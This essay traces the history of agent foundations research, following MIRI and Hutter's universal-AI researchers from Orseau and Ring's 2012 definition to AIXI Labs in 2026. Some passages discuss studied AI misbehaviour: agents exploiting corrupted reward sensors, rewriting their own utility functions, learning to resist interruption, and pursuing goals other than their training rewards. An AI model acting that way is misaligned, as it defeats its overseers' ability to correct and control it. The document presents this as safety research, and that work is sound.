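In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), Alex Altair tried to explain why the field puzzles people. He wrote that it isn't quite mathematics, because it concerns something in the real world, and isn't quite science, because its methods are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical. He spends his time reading maths books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt he needed an experiment. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks it would be too dangerous to build one just to study it. He also doesn't believe current AI models show the behaviour he wants to understand.

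An anonymous reader replied to the post that humans are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and that anyone can test current AI models cheaply. The reader argued that a theory of agency which explains nothing about either is unlikely to apply to the first really powerful systems. The reader also warned against judging by famous successes, because people remember the elegant theories that proved useful and forget the many more that didn't. Another reader, aysja, objected that Einstein, Szilard and Turing had all found basic concepts by thinking, and that most experiments produce nothing useful either. The first reader replied that it took experiments to tell the good theories from the bad ones.

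Altair relied on the example of Turing, who he said worked out the theory of computation to build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one recalled that Turing had been working on a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair acknowledged that he wasn't very confident of his version. With that correction, Turing's work is still a good example of theory that came before the machines, but a poor example of theorists setting out to solve a practical problem and succeeding without experiments. A third reader, Mateusz Bagiński, suggested that agency might turn out to resemble computation less than it resembles the subjects of complex-systems research, where researchers can prove a few things neatly but have to observe or simulate the rest.

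Altair moderated his position in his replies. By experiments he had meant things like running neural-network code, not all contact with reality. He said that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and that he will look for ways to apply his theory once he has one. After more than three years he didn't have one yet, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. This fairly describes early theoretical work, but outsiders can't tell at that stage whether the work is making progress. A follow-up post, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, concluded from the comments that people hadn't settled what agent foundations is.

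Wyeth offered a prediction in the discussion that others had been able to test. He had expected language models to be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from the universal distribution without extra training for the task, and he reported that this appeared to be true. He called the connection very loose. This example suggests that universal AI can produce testable claims, although this one is about prediction, not about being part of the world.

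### AIXI as common ground

In his series *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth proposes to make universal AI a central framework for MIRI's subject. He wants researchers to state AIXI's supposed limitations precisely within the theory, and he expects that many of them can be fixed there or won't arise in practice. In an older forum discussion about MIRI, one participant had described such work as a natural next step, since Hutter had turned his philosophical intuitions about intelligence into an equation, Yudkowsky had raised philosophical objections, and somebody then had to turn those objections into mathematics too.

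The theorems on joint AIXI show that this can work, since they supported part of MIRI's complaint. But not every complaint fits, and Wyeth himself no longer believes the theory can deal directly with limits on computation.

Wyeth went further in 2026 and argued that the AIXI perspective lies halfway between MIRI's way of thinking and machine-learning researchers'. He compared safety methods by how much of an AI's inner workings they assume people can see and control. Some methods only arrange incentives from outside, such as debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a weaker judge. Others try to control what a network learns by studying its fine structure during training. An approach based on AIXI would fall in between. Developers could obtain a model's predictions without being able to read its reasoning, and a planner would use those predictions to pursue an explicit reward.

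He thinks this matches current systems fairly well, because a language model in its first stage of training is close to a predictor of this kind. He concedes the match worsens later, when reinforcement learning trains the model's behaviour directly and leaves no visible planning step. He also thinks AI has so far improved itself by speeding up software engineering rather than rewriting its own program, so the Löbian obstacle hasn't mattered in the way people expected.

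A reader who likes AIXI objected that AIXI takes its utility function as given. Developers of real systems can't just write in a goal, because training may produce a system that pursues something other than what they rewarded. Safety researchers call this the inner alignment problem, and the reader thought AIXI didn't account for it.

Wyeth replied that AIXI also has to learn where its rewards come from, and that a bad prior can mislead it. For example, a robot with a dogmatic prior might tend one lamp forever because it expects to lose all future reward if it stops, and an observer might think it values lamps. But the robot's goal is still reward, and it is only mistaken about how to get it, whereas a trained network may not have reward as a goal at all. Wyeth acknowledged this difference, so his reply only partly answers the objection.

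Orseau and Ring's definition is better suited than AIXI to describing a gap between what designers want and what their program pursues, because the agent's program doesn't have to represent the utility function that people use to evaluate it. A program that pursues a goal of its own is still a candidate with a score, which may be high or low. However, the definition doesn't provide a way to detect or close such a gap.

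### How much the standards explain

The difference in standards explains fairly well why Fallenstein and Soares at MIRI used the 2012 definition as the setting for a puzzle about trust and didn't try to solve the equation. It also suggests why Orseau might have had little interest in their results.

MIRI's taste for puzzles does not explain why other universal-AI researchers made so little use of the definition. If it had been the main obstacle, the definition would probably have done better among people who shared Orseau's preferences. But Everitt and his co-authors went back to AIXI-style agents in 2016, and Hutter later doubted the definition's value. The definition also fell short of Orseau's own standards. Reflective oracles, by contrast, offered both convergence theorems and a solution to a puzzle about self-reference, and people from both groups worked on them together.

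## Where the work was published and where the researchers went

The two lines of work may have developed apart for more ordinary reasons than a difference in taste. The groups may have stopped seeing each other's papers, or the people who could have continued the work may have taken jobs that led them to other subjects. Both explanations can be tested against dates, because either change would have to come before the separation to have caused it.

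Interest in the 2012 definition faded early. Orseau and Ring appear to have published no sequel. MIRI's only paper that built on the definition came out in August 2014, and by January 2015 Soares was mentioning the definition only in a footnote. Nothing that began after 2015 can explain this loss of interest. The joint work on reflective oracles stopped later. Its paper appeared in 2016, and two of its three authors published a correction with Wyeth and Hutter only in 2025, so events after 2015 could explain that gap.

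### Conferences and forums

For several years both groups presented work at the AGI conferences. Orseau and Ring presented all four of their papers there, and Fallenstein and Soares presented their 2014 paper there too. Orseau edited that year's proceedings with Ben Goertzel and Javier Snaider, so he almost certainly knew of the paper, which had his own term, "space-time embedded intelligence", in its title. MIRI returned to the conference in 2015 with reflective AIXI.

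Most of MIRI's work appeared elsewhere. MIRI issued *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) as one of its own technical reports. It also ran the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for short technical posts, and from 2018 its researchers used the Alignment Forum, where they published "Embedded Agency". Demski and Garrabrant's reading list for the survey has 51 works, of which 23 are from blogs, forums or a wiki and four are MIRI technical reports. Hutter's group was meanwhile publishing at large academic conferences. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* lists papers from between 2017 and 2020 at IJCAI and AAAI, which cover all of AI, and at COLT, which covers learning theory.

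In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike complained that people in AI safety write many vague blog posts, which are hard to criticise or build on. He recommended writing technical papers for machine-learning conferences. He also warned that people who reason from first principles without connecting their ideas to the literature will keep repeating existing work. He was speaking about the safety community in general, and his own collaboration with MIRI had produced a conference paper.

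Ideas still passed between the groups. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg studied agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one, for instance because a sensor is faulty. The problem resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box. One of the remedies came from MIRI's Taylor, who in 2016 had proposed "quantilizers", agents that choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the best.

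Suppose an agent can settle in any of 100 places. Nine of them give a reward of 0.9. One appears to give 1 because its sensor is broken, but it actually gives 0. The rest give very little. An agent that maximises the reward it sees goes to the place with the broken sensor and gets 0. An agent that picks at random among the ten places that appear to give at least 0.9 gets 0.81 on average. Picking at random works only if most of the places that look good are good.

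Demski and Garrabrant put the 2017 paper on their reading list, along with Hutter's 2012 review and Leike's thesis. The main works refer to the other group as follows:

| Year | Work | Venue | Does it cite the other group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Orseau and Ring's definition | AGI conference | MIRI had no formal theory of embedded agents to cite |
| 2014 | Fallenstein and Soares on self-improvement | AGI conference | Yes, it builds on the 2012 definition |
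| 2015 | Soares on realistic world-models | MIRI technical report | Yes, the 2012 definition in a footnote |
| 2015 | Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano on reflective oracles | Online preprint | Yes, the 2012 definition under related work |
| 2015 | Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor on reflective AIXI | AGI conference | Yes, Hutter |
| 2016 | Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein on the grain of truth | Conference on Uncertainty in AI | Joint work, without the 2012 definition |
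| 2016 | Garrabrant and colleagues on logical induction | Online preprint | Yes, Hutter |
| 2017 | Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards | IJCAI | Yes, Taylor |
| 2018 | Everitt, Lea and Hutter's review of AGI safety | IJCAI | Yes, MIRI's agenda |
| 2018 | Demski and Garrabrant's survey | Alignment Forum, then online preprint | Yes, Hutter, Leike and the 2012 definition |
| 2025 | Wyeth and Hutter on joint AIXI | Online preprint | Yes, MIRI's survey and reflective AIXI |
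| 2025 | Meulemans and colleagues on agents that predict themselves | Online preprint | Yes, MIRI's survey and reflective oracles |
| 2026 | Wyeth on AIXI and AI safety | Web forum | Yes, it compares AIXI with MIRI's approach |

The 2012 definition appeared at an academic conference, but MIRI's researchers still cited it four times between 2014 and 2018. Where it was published therefore doesn't explain why they worked on other things.

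Separate venues may have done more to delay applying the 2011 theorems on predicting selected bits to joint AIXI, which nobody did until Wyeth and Hutter in 2025. Somebody who regularly read both literatures might have done it sooner. This is a guess, and one reason to doubt it is that Hutter had co-written the theorems and had been in contact with MIRI's circle since 2002.

### Jobs at DeepMind

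In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind, a London AI company that later hired many of the universal-AI researchers. Those hires came too late to affect the 2012 definition. Even Orseau, the only one who might have moved early enough, was still teaching in Paris when MIRI interviewed him in September 2013. He was at DeepMind by 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that had just hired Leike.

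Orseau remained interested in safety and in contact with people close to MIRI after starting his new job. In 2016 he published *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written a MIRI paper on AI systems that accept correction. They asked how people can interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to resist or seek interruptions. The Future of Humanity Institute also reported that Orseau and Leike were studying how learning algorithms react when their reward function changes, which it called the Jekyll-and-Hyde problem. Both projects concern algorithms that people can run. Orseau's employer may have encouraged this focus, but he had already told MIRI in 2013 that he wanted a practical theory.

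Orseau also kept working on theory. In 2013 he called Levin search not really practical. A decade later Google DeepMind listed a paper by Orseau, Hutter and Levi Lelis on a related method, Levin tree search. This method explores possible sequences of steps in an order that depends on a learned policy, and it has a proven limit on how much it must explore. If the policy gives a ten-step solution a probability of 1/100, the search examines at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 positions before finding it. That is much closer to the kind of result Orseau said he liked than anything in the 2012 paper. The bibliography *Laurent Orseau* also includes *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), so he was still working on Solomonoff's subject.

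Ring instead became chief executive of Cogitai, a start-up he founded with Peter Stone and Satinder Singh in September 2015. When it announced an investment from Sony, Cogitai (2016) said it aimed to build systems that learn continually from experience, as small children do. Sony later bought the company (Stone, *Research Statement*).

Ring probably did no more with the definition because continual learning had been his main subject since his doctoral thesis of 1994. His papers with Orseau were a departure from it, although he thought they had opened some deep philosophical questions to formal study. By 2013 he was publishing on how a learning agent can organise its behaviours and make forecasts. Cogitai came three years after the definition, too late to explain why he left it there.

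### Why Leike left theory

By his own account, Leike discovered AIXI in 2012 as a master's student, before most people expected much from deep learning. Nobody knew what kind of system would lead to AGI, so he chose a theory general enough to apply to any kind. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he went to Oxford after his doctorate because he still wanted to do theory. He stayed about six months and then joined DeepMind, which puts the move around the start of 2017.

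Leike had changed his mind after DeepMind's DQN program learned to play Atari games and AlphaGo beat a champion at Go. He concluded that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks using rewards, was promising and that safety researchers should work on it.

The mathematics Leike had learned in Canberra was little help with systems that use neural networks. Theorists can prove how long learning takes when a program stores a separate value for every situation. A neural network instead estimates many values from shared parameters, and Leike pointed out that even much simpler approximations can fail in an environment with two states.

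In a standard example, a program estimates the value of the first state as $w$ and the value of the second as $2w$. There are no rewards, so the correct value of $w$ is 0. Whenever the agent goes from the first state to the second, the program sets its estimate for the first to 0.9 times its estimate for the second:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; 0.9 \times 2w = 1.8\,w$$

If the program updates only on this step and $w$ starts at 1, $w$ becomes 1.8, then 3.24, and grows forever. Programs of this general kind still often worked in practice. Leike thought one could either try to develop better theory, which many smart people had long attempted, or switch to experiments, and he chose experiments.

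He still found AIXI useful for thinking about advanced agents in general terms, but thought he had made the mistake of "getting lost in some of the technical details", which matter for publishing a paper but have less to do with real systems. He also came to believe that people who want to make AGI safe should be part of the projects that build it, and he doubted that theoretical work could solve the problem by informing a few decisions about algorithms. When Wiblin and Harris asked about approaches outside machine learning, he mentioned MIRI's agenda and said it would probably suit someone with a doctorate in logic.

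Leike's account of why he left AIXI is good evidence about the joint work on reflective oracles, because it explains why one of the three authors stopped. He never mentioned Orseau and Ring's paper, so his account isn't evidence about the 2012 definition.

Taylor left MIRI in 2017. That year Leike published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with Christiano, who had worked on reflective oracles with MIRI, and Legg, who had devised the intelligence measure based on AIXI. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two video clips looked better. People from both traditions were working together again, but their new subject drew little on the earlier work of either.

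### The researchers who stayed in Canberra

If the 2012 definition was neglected mainly because researchers took jobs at DeepMind, those who hadn't yet moved there should have used it more. Hutter didn't join the company until 2019. Everitt was a doctoral student at the Australian National University when he co-wrote two 2016 AGI conference papers close to Orseau and Ring's subject. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc* lists both.

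The first, on self-modification, starts from the observation that any agent inside its environment could in principle change its own program. Everitt and his co-authors distinguished three ways for an agent to judge such a change. For example, a chess program might value a win at 1 and win 60 per cent of its games. If it rewrote its utility function so that every result counted as 1, it would have no reason to play well and would win, say, 10 per cent.

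- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It expects 1 per game and makes the change.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee that the change would alter its play. It expects 0.6 either way, so it might make the change by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and foresees the worse play. It expects 0.1 with the change and 0.6 without it, so it leaves itself alone.

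In the second paper, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpreted the probability missing from AIXI's predictions as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. Death then has a value of 0, because no more rewards follow.

This means that adding a constant to every reward, or subtracting one, can change the agent's choices, though it would have no effect on an agent that can't end its own stream of rewards. If living gives a reward of 0.5 per step and death gives 0, the agent prefers to live. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living gives −0.5 per step while death still gives 0, so the agent prefers to die.

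Martin and colleagues also proved that the agent's belief in its own survival rises over time, because each step it survives is evidence against the hypotheses that predicted its death. This is relevant to the anvil problem, since an agent that has been lucky for a long time becomes more confident that it will survive, whether or not it is safer.

Orseau and Ring had designed their framework for agents that can die and whose programs can change. Martin, Everitt and Hutter were working on these subjects and had the training to use the framework, but they chose to modify AIXI. They may have preferred a theory they could prove results in, though they don't give this reason in their papers. Changing jobs can't have been the reason for their choice.

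The researchers' later moves do little to explain why the two lines of work developed apart. John Aslanides, whose master's thesis Leike and Hutter supervised, has been at DeepMind since 2017, according to his website. Everitt was there by February 2023, when Stockholm University's *He became an AI researcher* described his work on a more unified theory of safe AI. His research had turned to the incentives that an agent's design creates, and ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane* lists a 2021 paper on that subject by Everitt, Legg and others.

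### MIRI's change of plan

MIRI's change of direction in 2017 came too late to have caused the neglect of the 2012 definition. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, MIRI announced that it was exploring new research directions while continuing its agent foundations work. It later called 2017 "a big transitional year" because the new projects involved much more programming.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (November 2018) explained a decision to share less of its research by default. One worry was that publishing some results could help others build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. The policy applied to MIRI's research overall, according to its *2018 in review* (2019).

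Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to build on an organisation's work, but MIRI's new policy came nearly four years after Soares's footnote. MIRI also kept publishing some of its work on agent foundations. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the policy and "Embedded Agency" together, and Demski and Garrabrant were still revising the survey in 2020. The policy may have hidden later work on embedded agents, but outsiders can't know how much.

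Yudkowsky and Soares eventually came to feel that their past alignment research had failed, and MIRI turned away from technical research. A researcher whom MIRI had funded later wrote that many people took this as a sign that the whole approach was doomed. The researcher thought MIRI had made solid contributions but, out of hubris, had paid too little attention to earlier work by others, and had become something of an echo chamber. MIRI had never pressed the researcher to keep quiet, but the researcher had still felt uncomfortable criticising a funder.

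This is first-hand testimony that MIRI was inward-looking, and the habits it describes could have existed before 2015. However, when asked which earlier work MIRI had neglected, the researcher named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, but not universal AI. That fits the citations, since MIRI's researchers had read Hutter closely and used his work more than most academics did.

Orseau and Ring don't appear to have written about why they didn't develop their definition further. Leike explained in interviews why he moved away from theory, and MIRI's critics described a general attitude. Any more specific account of what became of the 2012 paper has to be inferred from dates and publications.

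### Meeting again

Contact picked up again after most of these moves. In 2024, five years after joining DeepMind, Hutter gave a talk at the Australian AI Safety Forum on using AIXI to help make superintelligence safe. He then worked with Wyeth on joint AIXI and with Meulemans and colleagues on agents that predict themselves. A job at DeepMind evidently didn't prevent this kind of research, at least for someone as senior as Hutter.

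Wyeth presented the work on joint AIXI in 2025 at a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks from advanced technology, had supported this research. Wyeth asked theoretical computer scientists to help strengthen the results and told them they didn't need to know much about agent foundations. Also in 2025, the universal-AI researchers set up a website as a community hub, with regular research meetings.

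In 2026 Wyeth and a colleague started AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that takes AIXI to stand for "AI X-risk Initiative", where "X-risk" means existential risk. A programme of the UK's AI Security Institute provides part of its funding. The founders want to make a stronger technical case that superintelligence would be dangerous. They also want to develop safety measures for variants of AIXI and then adapt those measures to systems based on language models. Their first research fellows work on both agent foundations and reinforcement learning.

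They describe part of their mission as not very different from MIRI's historical one, but they intend to publish openly, and they refer readers to MIRI's 2018 policy for comparison. They think superintelligence will probably arrive too soon for their theoretical work to speed it up much.

Much of their approach to safety follows Michael Cohen's work on cautious versions of AIXI. In a 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter described a pessimistic agent that considers a set of plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model in which that plan does worst. The agent would choose a plan that earns 0.5 under both of two models over one that earns 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The guarantee is similar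 to that of MIRI's 2014 design, but Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on Bayesian learning instead of formal proofs.

A reader of the founders' announcement doubted that AIXI is the right model for this work. AIXI treats reward as its goal, while developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want, so an agent that ignores what the signal is for solves a different problem from the developers'. The reader thought the mathematics behind AIXI could still be useful, but that a better starting point would be a game in which the agent tries to help a person whose wishes it doesn't fully know.

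The founders concede that they still need a more rigorous argument for their central claim, that agents which keep learning over long periods become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful. Wyeth has begun to prioritize direct work on AI safety over curiosity-driven work on agent foundations. He now thinks very powerful AI may arrive soon, partly because his earlier beliefs about the limits of language models led to poor predictions.
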